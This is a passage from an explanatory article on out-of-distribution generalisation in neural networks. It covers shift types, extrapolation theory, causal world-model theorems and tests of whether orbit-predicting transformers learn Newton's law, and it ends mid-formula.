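# Out-of-distribution generalisation: do neural networks trained on natural environments work in new ones?

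## What counts as a new setting for a trained model?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct answers in situations unlike those in its training examples. Machine learning researchers study it because most models end up in such situations. Engineers train a robot in some homes and sell it for use in others, and a weather model fitted to past decades has to make forecasts in a warmer climate. A model may pass every test on familiar data and still fail in a new setting. Whether it fails depends on what changed, and on whether the model learned the rule behind the examples or only something that happened to accompany that rule in the training data.

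A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a developer collects examples that pair an input x with a correct output y. A training program computes the network's outputs, measures their error (often as the squared difference from the correct outputs), and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats these steps many times. Training succeeds with any weights that give low error on the examples, whether or not the resulting function resembles the process that generated the data.

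A ball thrown at 45 degrees over level ground, with negligible air resistance, lands at a distance R = v²/g, where v is the launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s² on Earth. A model could be trained to predict this distance from the launch speed, using example throws at speeds from 1 to 4 m/s, spaced 0.01 m/s apart. The distances in these examples run from 0.10 m to 1.63 m.

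Because a large network can store its examples outright, developers keep some back and measure the error on those. Write P(x,y) for the training distribution: the range of situations, with their frequencies, from which the training examples come. If the held-out examples come from P too, their average error is a good estimate of the error on further cases from P. In use, however, the cases come from some distribution Q(x,y). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, splits the error there into two parts:

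error under Q = error under P + Δ

Here Δ is how much worse the model performs when the distribution changes from P to Q. The model is working in-distribution when Q equals P, in which case Δ is zero, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ. A held-out test set from P cannot measure Δ in the OOD case, however large it is, because two functions can agree wherever P supplies examples and differ by any amount elsewhere.

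### Kinds of distribution shift

Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) listed six terms that researchers had used for the same basic idea, then proposed formal definitions. Those definitions use the two ways of factoring a joint distribution, P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y), where P(y|x) is the probability of an output given an input.

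In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same, as with faster throws on Earth. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses another example, in which a robot works at a table of a new colour. This changes the camera images but not the right way to pick up an object.

In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a model uses a machine's vibration to predict whether a bearing is worn. Worn and sound bearings each vibrate the same way in every factory, but older factories have more worn ones. Suppose also that one vibration reading is 20 times as likely from a worn bearing as from a sound one. In a newer factory where 1 bearing in 100 is worn, a bearing with that reading has a 17 per cent chance of being worn. In an older factory where 1 in 5 is worn, the chance is 83 per cent. A model fitted in the newer factory will therefore classify too many worn bearings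 as sound in the older one.

Concept shift is a change in the mechanism, P(y|x). The same throw on the Moon, where g is 1.62 m/s², lands in a different place. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this the hardest kind of shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and outputs. A faster throw on the Moon changes both P(x) and P(y|x). In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered this combination impossible to solve.

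The same change can fit the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift. Each speed gives exactly one distance and each distance comes from exactly one speed, so a switch to faster throws fits both definitions. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, notes that the two can coincide when the input fully determines the label. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish them by whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Faster throws are therefore covariate shift, because speed is the input and causes the distance. A change in the share of worn bearings is label shift, because wear is the label and causes the vibration.

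### Four tests with one ball

Suppose one model of the ball has learned a general rule from its examples and computes v²/9.81, while another stores every training throw and returns the distance of the most similar one. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) calls the second behaviour case-based generalisation, which means imitating the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Between 1 and 4 m/s, the stored throws are so close together that the copied distance is never wrong by more than about 4 mm. Both models therefore look perfect in-distribution when distances are measured in centimetres.

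They differ on other throws. Suppose also that every training throw up to 2.5 m/s used a red ball, that every faster one used a blue ball, and that the case-based model receives the ball's colour as well as its speed.

| Test | Throw | True distance | Rule v²/9.81 | Copy of the nearest training throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen speed inside the range | blue, 3.005 m/s | 0.92 m | 0.92 m | 0.92 m |
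| New combination of familiar factors | red, 3.5 m/s | 1.25 m | 1.25 m | 1.25 m if speed decides what is nearest, 0.64 m if colour does |
| Speed beyond the range | blue, 10 m/s | 10.19 m | 10.19 m | 1.63 m |
| Changed mechanism | blue, 3 m/s, on the Moon | 5.56 m | 0.92 m | 0.92 m |

The unseen speed requires interpolation, which means predicting between known values of a factor. This is easy here because the known values are close together. If the training set had no throws between 2 and 3 m/s, a test at 2.5 m/s would still be interpolation, but it would also be out-of-distribution. The nearest stored throws would then give 0.41 m or 0.92 m, while the true distance is 0.64 m.

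The fast red ball tests combinatorial generalisation, which means handling a new combination of elements that each occurred in training. Kang and colleagues place it between the in-distribution case and full novelty. Red and 3.5 m/s both appeared in training, but a model that has learned to associate colour with distance will make a wrong prediction when they are combined.

Predicting the throw at 10 m/s requires extrapolation, which means predicting beyond the known values. Real networks don't necessarily match either of the idealised models here. For example, a common type continues the last straight piece of its fitted curve. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) illustrates this with networks fitted to x².

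The rule does exactly as badly as the copy on the Moon, so failure there is not evidence that a model lacks a rule. A model whose only input is speed must give the same prediction for a 3 m/s throw in both places. Adding lunar throws to the training set would not fix this. With equal numbers of throws from each place, the prediction with the lowest squared error at 3 m/s is the average, 3.24 m, which is wrong in both.

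The model has no input that carries information about gravity. If we add g as an input, P(R|v,g) is the same everywhere, and moving to the Moon becomes a covariate shift, with a value of g far outside the training range. Whether the move changes the mechanism or only the inputs therefore depends on which variables the model receives.

The information can also come from an example. If a lunar throw at 2 m/s lands at 2.47 m, anyone who knows that distance grows with the square of speed can multiply by (3/2)² to get 5.56 m for a throw at 3 m/s. So it matters whether a test is zero-shot, meaning that the model gets no examples from the new setting, either through further training or in the prompt. Few-shot prompting puts a few examples in the prompt, which gives the model information about the task without changing its weights. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are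 in-context learners*, found that such examples lowered the error rates of commercial video models on many vision and reasoning tasks.

However, a model tested "zero-shot" may have seen similar material in its original training. A video model, for example, might be tested zero-shot in a lunar setting after training on plenty of footage of astronauts. The term therefore means little without a statement of what was new to the model.

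### Inside or outside the training data?

The limits of the training range are easy to see when only one factor varies, but harder to define for a photograph, which consists of thousands of numbers. Under the standard geometric definition, a model interpolates when a new point lies in the convex hull of the training points (the smallest shape without dents that contains them all). In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued that interpolation in this sense almost never happens in data with more than 100 dimensions.

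A simplified calculation shows why. With 1,000 training examples, any one coordinate of a new example from the same source has a 99.8 per cent chance of falling between the smallest and largest training values. With 1,000 independent coordinates, the chance that all of them do is only about 13.5 per cent, and even then the example may lie outside the hull.

If we took this literally, every success of an image classifier would count as extrapolation. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied by looking at the last internal layer of typical networks, where most test samples do lie inside the hull of the training set. Measures of closeness to the training data also predicted accuracy better than hull membership did. The reply seems right that, in practice, whether a sample counts as inside or outside depends on how one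 describes the data, and that raw pixels are a poor description. For physical systems, it is usually clearer to name the factor, such as speed, and ask whether its value fell within the training range.

A benchmark labelled "OOD" may still test a model on data similar to its training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 tests by withholding groups of materials from training, such as every material that contains a given chemical element. Most of the withheld materials lay in regions of the models' representation space that the training data covered well. The researchers therefore distinguish between statistically OOD data, in which some attribute has a different distribution than in the training data, and representationally OOD data, which lie outside the region that the training data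 covered.

Similarly, the out-of-distribution split in *TabularMath* (2026) trains models on the low outputs of a computation and tests them on the high ones. In its school-mathematics problems, 96.2 per cent of the test answers exceeded every training answer, but in 82.3 per cent of the queries every input was within its training range. The split is therefore a harder test of generalisation to new outputs than to new inputs.

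For systems that act, more parts of the setting can change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) distinguish five in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. For a ball-throwing robot, these would be the starting position, the camera, the mechanism that carries out the chosen action, the physics of the throw, and the scoring of the result. No method did best under every change in the benchmarks and experiments they examined. A robot's success under new lighting doesn't show how well it will throw a heavier ball.

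### Why the same data can yield a rule or a copy

Infinitely many curves pass through the same training throws. The curve a learner learns depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. The choice of inputs is one source of this bias. Taking logarithms turns R = v²/g into log R = 2 log v − log g, a straight line. A learner restricted to straight lines in those coordinates can recover the slope from noise-free throws below 4 m/s and give the correct answer at 10 m/s. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) proves exact extrapolation of this kind for several such transformations, but someone has to choose the right one.

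A missing bias can hurt just as much. In the materials tests by Li and colleagues, a language model that read text descriptions of crystals did well in-distribution but came last in most tests on an element withheld from training. The researchers suggest this may be because the other models received chemical properties that show which elements resemble each other, whereas the language model received each element as a separate text symbol, with nothing to connect an unfamiliar symbol to familiar ones.

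Networks of the same type can generalise by rule or by resemblance to examples, so the question of whether networks learn rules has no single answer. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) found that transformers, the design behind most language models, did addition by relying on similar sums from training, which cannot work for numbers with more digits than any in the training set. But *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) found that transformers trained on artificial data generalised by rule from information stored in their weights, and almost entirely by resemblance from examples in the prompt. Language models trained on ordinary text were surprisingly rule-based even with examples in the prompt, and larger models were more so.

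### Large and narrow data

No experimenter varies one factor at a time in natural data, so even an enormous dataset can contain few values of some factor. A million throws on the Earth's surface, for example, contain practically one value of g, which differs by about half a per cent between the equator and the poles. At 3 m/s, that difference moves the landing point by 5 mm. The formulas v²/g and v²/9.81 therefore fit all million throws about equally well. A single accurate throw on the Moon would distinguish them, even though another million on Earth would not.

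*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) treats gaps in a training set as a separate limitation from the set's size. Collection methods create many of these gaps. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the examples of social scientists who survey students at their own university because they are easy to reach, and remote sensors that break down at different rates, so some areas supply more data than others.

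Natural data also contain factors that always occur together, as colour and speed did in the example. Zhao describes a simple model with two features, one that determines the answer in every environment and one that agrees with the answer at a rate that varies between environments. The second is a spurious cue, which predicts the right answer in training but has no lasting connection with it. If the rate of agreement is the same throughout the training data, a network can't tell from them that the cue is unreliable, and may well use it if it is easier to learn than the first feature. Data from environments with different rates can show that the cue is unreliable.

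Collecting data for every combination of factors is rarely feasible. Kang and colleagues list some of the factors that vary for a robot: the speed of objects, the positions of its joints, the camera angle, the background and the goal of the task. Ten factors with ten values each make ten billion combinations. A million examples, each with a different combination, would cover one in ten thousand of them.

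## What does theory say a network will do outside its training data?

Without some assumption about how the world behaves, no learner can expect to beat guessing on cases it has not seen. This is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. For example, if three inputs to a yes-or-no question are missing from the training set, their correct answers could form any of eight patterns, and the training data fit all eight equally well. Averaged over the eight patterns, a large network gets one and a half answers right, the same as flipping a coin.

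That average gives equal weight to every pattern, including worlds where a thrown ball travels v²/g at speeds up to 4 m/s and lands anywhere at higher speeds. The real world is more regular, so a preference for simple or smooth functions usually helps. But this preference is part of the learner's inductive bias, and the training data cannot confirm that it is right outside their range.

### Equal scores, different models

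*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. One of its examples is a standard epidemic model, in which each infected person infects β others a day while nearly everybody is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Infections at that stage grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, but the first epidemic peaks with 30 per cent of the population infected at once and the second with less than 5 per cent. The paper shows two fits whose peaks are orders of magnitude apart. Which fit the training program returned depended on the initial value of D.

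They found the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

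This spread arose because the training data allowed several solutions, and chance determined which one each copy reached. A spurious cue in the photographs can't explain the spread on its own. All 50 copies learned from the same photographs, so a shared cue should have made them fail in the same way.

This makes it hard to pick a good model in advance. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure, mainly from genetic data. The models' performance on a British test group had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with their performance on a non-British group, where 1 would mean the same ranking in both. The model that scored best on the British test group was therefore not a safe choice for the non-British group.

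### A bound on the error in a new setting

Some guarantees are possible if one knows how the new inputs differ from the old ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known one, for classifiers that answer yes or no:

target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

The source error is the classifier's error rate on the training distribution, and the target error is its error rate in the new setting. The other two terms depend on H, the set of classifiers the learner chooses from.

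Two classifiers in H may disagree more often in one setting than in the other. The divergence d (in full, the HΔH-divergence) is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate, over all pairs of classifiers in H.

λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is large when no classifier in H works well on both the source and the target.

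Suppose a classifier has to predict whether a thrown ball will travel more than 1 m. On Earth, it does if its speed is above 3.13 m/s. The training speeds are spread evenly between 1 and 4 m/s, and H contains every rule of the form "yes above a certain speed". Training finds the correct cut-off, 3.13 m/s, so the source error is zero.

| Throws in use | ½ d | λ | Bound on error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
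| Earth, 2 to 5 m/s | 0.33 | 0 | 33% | 0% |
| Earth, 5 to 8 m/s | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Moon, 1 to 4 m/s | 0 | 0.62 | 62% | 62% |

For speeds of 2 to 5 m/s, cut-offs at 1 and 2 m/s disagree on a third of the training throws and on none of the new ones, which gives the 0.33. For speeds of 5 to 8 m/s, the new speeds don't overlap with the training speeds, so the bound doesn't limit the error, although the classifier makes none. On the Moon, the inputs have the same distribution as in training, so the divergence is zero. But the correct cut-off there is 1.27 m/s, so no rule in H is correct in both places, and λ accounts for the whole error.

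The bound is loose in the two Earth cases because it has to hold for every classifier in H, including ones that training would never produce. With a more flexible H, the bound can be exact. A network that can represent any boundary might classify throws correctly up to 4 m/s and get every faster throw wrong. Its error on throws between 2 and 5 m/s would then be 33 per cent, the most the bound allows.

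Nobody can measure λ without labelled examples from the new setting. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the divergence, and Ben-David and colleagues suggest doing this by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. But a large network could probably learn to tell pictures of one kitchen from pictures of another almost perfectly. Half the divergence would then be close to 1, and the bound would guarantee almost nothing about a household robot's error rate in the new kitchen.

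An estimate from samples also needs a margin for sampling error. This margin grows with the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled examples from each setting, the margin at 95 per cent confidence is 0.68, which exceeds the 0.5 error rate of random guessing even before adding the other terms.

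### Straight lines beyond the data

A tighter prediction has to consider which function training returns. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) analyses this for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of them computes a function made of straight pieces, so its output in any direction must follow a straight line far enough from the data.

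Xu and colleagues showed that the network's output becomes nearly linear soon after the data end. They proved that, along any direction from the origin, the slope of the output approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to distance. The proof covers idealised two-layer networks with infinitely many units, trained in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in predictions outside the training range.

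The thrown ball's distance, v²/9.81, is 1.63 m at 4 m/s and is rising there by 0.82 m for each extra metre per second. A network that continued this slope would predict 6.5 m for a throw at 10 m/s, where the true distance is 10.2 m. At 40 m/s it would predict 31 m, where the true distance is 163 m. These predictions are better than copying the nearest training throw, but they still don't follow v²/9.81.

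Xu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network can extrapolate a linear function correctly if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant in the training data, or restricted some inputs to one sign, the errors outside the data grew much larger. They suggest that spurious cues do harm for the same reason. If camels appear only in deserts, for example, the training data lack some combinations of features and so don't cover every direction.

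Few physical laws are linear, but Xu and colleagues hypothesise that a network will still extrapolate well if its designer builds the right non-linear operations into the architecture or the inputs, so that the trained parts only have to learn linear steps. For example, a network meant to compute v²/9.81 only has to learn to divide by 9.81 if it receives v² instead of v.

One test was finding the shortest route through a network of roads. For each junction, a standard algorithm repeatedly adds the length of each connecting road to the best distance found so far for the neighbour at its other end, then takes the minimum over all the neighbours. A neural network with the minimum built in only had to learn the addition, and it worked on larger road networks and unfamiliar road lengths. A version that summed over neighbours instead had to learn the minimum as well, and extrapolated badly.

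In another test, the networks received the masses, positions and velocities of several bodies moving under gravity and predicted their next velocities. They did poorly on masses and distances outside the training range. The researchers then supplied, for each pair of bodies, the mass of one multiplied by the displacement between them and divided by the cube of the distance, which is Newton's inverse-square law apart from a constant. Extrapolation improved, even though the networks could in principle have computed this quantity from the original inputs.

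The evidence for this hypothesis is good but limited, because Xu and colleagues proved it only for one simple task on graphs. Applying it also requires the designer to know the form of the law in advance. A designer who leaves out the right operation may not notice, because a flexible network can approximate the curve well inside the training range, where the usual tests take place.

*Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proves that networks with sigmoid or tanh units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, converge exponentially to a constant far from the data. Such a network would predict nearly the same distance for every sufficiently fast throw. How soon it levels off depends on its weights.

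Dakhmouche and Gorji also offer a broader explanation of why physical laws extrapolate better than networks. The Navier–Stokes equations, for example, describe both smooth and turbulent fluid flow, while a network trained only on smooth flow makes large errors on turbulence. Dakhmouche and Gorji classify functions by the differential equations those functions satisfy, and argue that networks repeat one kind of building block too often and lack "structural variability". They prove that if all of a model's building blocks satisfy the same linear differential equation, some functions will fit the data closely and still lie arbitrarily far from anything the model can produce. This proof does not explain the failures of sigmoid networks, whose building blocks satisfy no such shared equation. The levelling-off result explains those failures more directly.

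To test the idea, they combined several small sigmoid networks of different depths into one. Its mean squared error when extrapolating a sine wave was 0.08, against 1.17 for a standard network. On a quadratic curve the error fell only from 0.22 to 0.15, and on a tanh curve it rose from 0.002 to 0.008. On electricity data the improvement ranged from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent, depending on how far ahead the network had to predict. These are small tests with a single input. A sum of sigmoid networks must also eventually level off, so it cannot follow a sine wave indefinitely.

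### Which convex hull matters?

Balestriero and colleagues argue that almost every new image lies outside the convex hull of the training images, because the amount of data needed to prevent this grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If they are right, the straight-line result seems to be bad news for image models. For points spread evenly through a solid sphere in d dimensions, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. The formula is exact only in the limit, but it gives about 50 points for 20 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100.

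Balestriero and colleagues generated data from a single hidden number that moved along a bent path through many dimensions. Although only one number varied, the amount of data needed to enclose a new point grew exponentially with the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space containing the path. This result addresses part of the usual objection, which is that images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels and that the hull of those underlying factors is what matters.

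This experiment does not refute the reply, because a point can be outside the hull of the training data in one representation and inside it in another. The tip of a clock's minute hand moves in a circle, so if a training set contains its position at every minute except the 23rd, the missing position lies outside the hull of the other 59. But the missing time lies midway between two training times, and averaging the positions at minutes 22 and 24 gives an answer that is wrong by only about 0.5 per cent of the hand's length. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) contains a similar illustration in two dimensions.

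The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that whether a point lies inside the training hull is a poor guide to how well a network performs on it. The theorem on ReLU networks concerns points further and further out in some direction, and a new photograph is usually not that far out. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that all test images fall outside the training hull, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited".

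Finding the right factors is harder. Nobody has a complete list for natural photographs, and a network's internal features are an unreliable substitute. Balestriero and colleagues picked features at random from the 512 that a network trained on ImageNet computes for each image. With 10 features, 90 per cent of the ImageNet test images lay inside the training hull. With 30, only 1 per cent did. Bonnasse-Gahot found most test samples inside the hull at the last layer of other networks, so whether test images lie inside it seems to depend on the network, the layer and the number of features.

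Checking that each factor is within its training range is not enough, even if the list of factors is complete. The fast red ball in the earlier example has a colour and a speed that are each within range, but it lies outside the hull of the training combinations because every red ball in that hull is slow.

### What a robust agent must contain

Another approach is to work out what any system needs to cope with new settings, however it was built. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which makes good decisions under a wide enough range of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. Such a model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. The shifts are interventions, such as forcing a variable to a fixed value. The agent knows what has changed but gets no further training.

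The proof extracts the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an inspector replaces a bearing whenever it is more likely to be worn than sound, and we want to use only these decisions to find a causal probability p, the chance that running a bearing without oil wears it out. We tell the inspector that a share q of the bearings are certainly sound and that the rest ran without oil, then raise q until the inspector stops replacing them. If that happens at q = 0.375, then 0.625 × p = 0.5, so p must be 0.8.

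By asking enough questions of this kind, we can recover the causal model of all the variables that affect the outcome. The theorem holds for almost all decision tasks in which the agent's choice does not alter the environment. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these shifts.

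Some kinds of robustness are therefore impossible to learn from some datasets. For example, records of machine vibration and wear show how often the two occur together but not, without further assumptions, which causes the other. The direction matters if someone fits dampers to the machines, because dampers reduce vibration but leave wear unchanged if wear is the cause. A learner that cannot determine the causal direction from its data has no guarantee of predicting well after such a change.

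Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about new goals in a fixed environment. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n sub-goals. The agent must succeed at every goal up to this depth at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Anyone who can query it can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

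√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The questions are again either-or choices. Suppose a robot always throws a ball at a basket in the same way. We give it a goal it can meet either by scoring at most k times in 100 throws or by scoring more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these. If its choice switches at around k = 70 as we raise k, its behaviour implies that each throw has about a 70 per cent chance of success.

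For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.25 at depth 10 and 0.07 at depth 100. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the maximum error at depth 100 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard without learning that the event is possible. Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach in its next step.

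Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended this result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) qualified it in *World Models in Pieces*. They proved that if an imperfect agent always takes the same action for a given state and goal, no limit below 100 per cent on its failure rate can hold for all goals at unlimited depth. They argue that real agents know some parts of their environment well and others badly, and they give guarantees for single transitions instead.

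The original theorem's conclusion may hold approximately even when its assumptions are not fully met. Richens and colleagues tested an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth, the agent failed completely at some goals, but the model of the environment they recovered from it was still accurate on average. The recovered model was more accurate when the agent could handle deeper goals.

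The agent "contains" a model here only in the sense that someone could compute the model from the agent's choices. A table that listed a good action for every situation and goal would qualify, though it would do no planning. Success at new goals also doesn't imply success in new environments. For example, a robot could know the odds of every throw on Earth without knowing what would happen on the Moon. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

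Both theorems assume an agent that is already robust, so they do not imply that ordinary training produces one. Richens and Everitt say that an incentive to learn a causal model does not mean simple reward training is enough to learn one, and that no agent can learn a model that its data do not determine. For example, an agent that has only seen throws on Earth can learn little about how different gravity would affect them.

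Experiments are therefore needed to find out what real networks contain. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that agents built on language models often have only partial world models, spread across prompts, weights, tools and controller code. Richens and Everitt discuss a more encouraging case, in which a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution.

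## Does a network that predicts planetary orbits learn the law of gravity?

There are two well-known ways to predict a planet's orbit. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, so anyone who knows the ellipse and the planet's speed along it can calculate where the planet will be next year. Later that century Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force between the two bodies,

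F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For a single planet the two accounts give nearly the same predictions, but only Newton's also applies to a thrown ball. A network that predicts orbits well could have learned either account, or neither.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with 10 million simulated solar systems. Each had one star and up to ten planets, and the simulation ignored the planets' slight pull on one another. It recorded 1,000 positions per solar system, either a week or six months apart. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict each position from the earlier ones. Its training set held 20 billion tokens (the separate items of a sequence), mostly x and y coordinates.

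On solar systems held back from training, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they explained more than 99.99% of the variation. Even 100 steps ahead, their squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of a prediction that the planet had stayed still. But the held-out systems came from the same simulator as the training data, so this result doesn't show which account the network learned.

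### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues therefore taught the trained network new tasks from very few examples and examined its predictions for other inputs. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that any learner generalises better on some functions than on others. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should favour functions of the solar system's state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies.

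The inductive bias probe works as follows:

1. Make a small dataset that pairs each input with an output computed from its state. For the orbits, each dataset had 100 examples, and the output was a random weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset, which means training it further from its existing weights.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
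4. Repeat this for 100 datasets, and measure how similar the predictions are for each pair of inputs.

Many reasonable extrapolations fit 100 examples, so the probe compares the similarities with those of an oracle instead of scoring accuracy. The oracle is a simple model that receives the true state as its input, and it gives similar predictions for orbits in similar states. The orbit network often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

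For systems with a limited number of states and yes-or-no outputs, the probe reduces to two scores:

R-IB = probability of the same prediction for two inputs in the same state

D-IB = 1 − probability of the same prediction for two inputs in different states

Suppose a piece moves along a line of five squares, starting on square 1. The input is a list of moves and the state is the square where the piece ends up. Each dataset assigns 0 or 1 to every square at random. After fine-tuning on four such datasets, a network might make these predictions:

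| Moves | Final square | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| right, stay, stay | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| right, right, stay | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two inputs end on the same square and get the same prediction in three of the four datasets, so R-IB is 0.75. The third input ends on a different square. Its prediction differs from the first input's in one dataset and from the second's in two, which is three of eight comparisons, so D-IB is 0.375. An oracle would have an R-IB of 1 and an average D-IB of 0.5, since random labels for two squares agree half the time. A network that always predicted 1 would also have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0.

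Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on move lists for five squares always picked a legal next move but scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The researchers also trained networks on records of games of Othello. The networks' first choice of next move was legal more than 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned them to output the board itself, the boards often contained errors, but many of the wrong boards allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The networks had recovered enough of the board to list the legal moves, which is all that their original training required. In the probe, the networks tended to make more similar predictions for two different boards if those boards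 allowed the same moves, which supports this explanation.

The Othello scores also give some reason to doubt the probe. A transformer that started from random weights, with no Othello training, had about the same R-IB as the trained one (0.71 against 0.70) and a higher D-IB (0.84 against 0.62). Yet the trained transformer was much better at learning which player had more pieces on the board, with 96 per cent accuracy against 75 per cent for the untrained one. A low probe score therefore doesn't mean a network has learned nothing useful about the state. Among the trained networks, however, better probe scores went with better results on new tasks of this kind.

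### The force test

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the orbit network to predict the force on each planet. When they used our own solar system and supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, its predictions were poor. Next they used 10,000 simulated systems and had the network predict only the strength of the force. They ran a symbolic regression, which is a computer search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, on the predictions for five samples. The five formulas it found were all different, and none resembled Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not involve the distance r, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search recovered Newton's law from an oracle's predictions every time.

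Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples were drawn at random from one test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. A simpler explanation is that no short formula fits the predictions, so the search for one returned a different poor fit each time.

The oracle in this test was a case-based model that looked up the two training cases with the most similar states and used their forces. This was enough to reproduce Newton's formula because the researchers had picked test cases with states close to those in training. The force test therefore shows that the network did not group orbits by physical state, but a network could pass it without being able to extrapolate.

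Vafa and colleagues also recovered a wrong force law when they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses instead of tiny planets around a huge star. The formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, falls off too fast with distance and leaves out the second mass. They also gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) an orbit and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor.

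### Kepler with a long context, Newton with a short one

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, which are random at the start of training. The lists for neighbouring bins are then no more similar than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

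Liu and colleagues tested how well the network had learned the bins' coordinates using a linear probe, which fits a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers to a known quantity. The best fit to the true coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86. In this representation, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points. A network with such a poor representation of space will have difficulty computing distances, which Newton's law depends on.

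More data or fewer bins should improve the map. In small experiments on sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that its error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33/D^1.15

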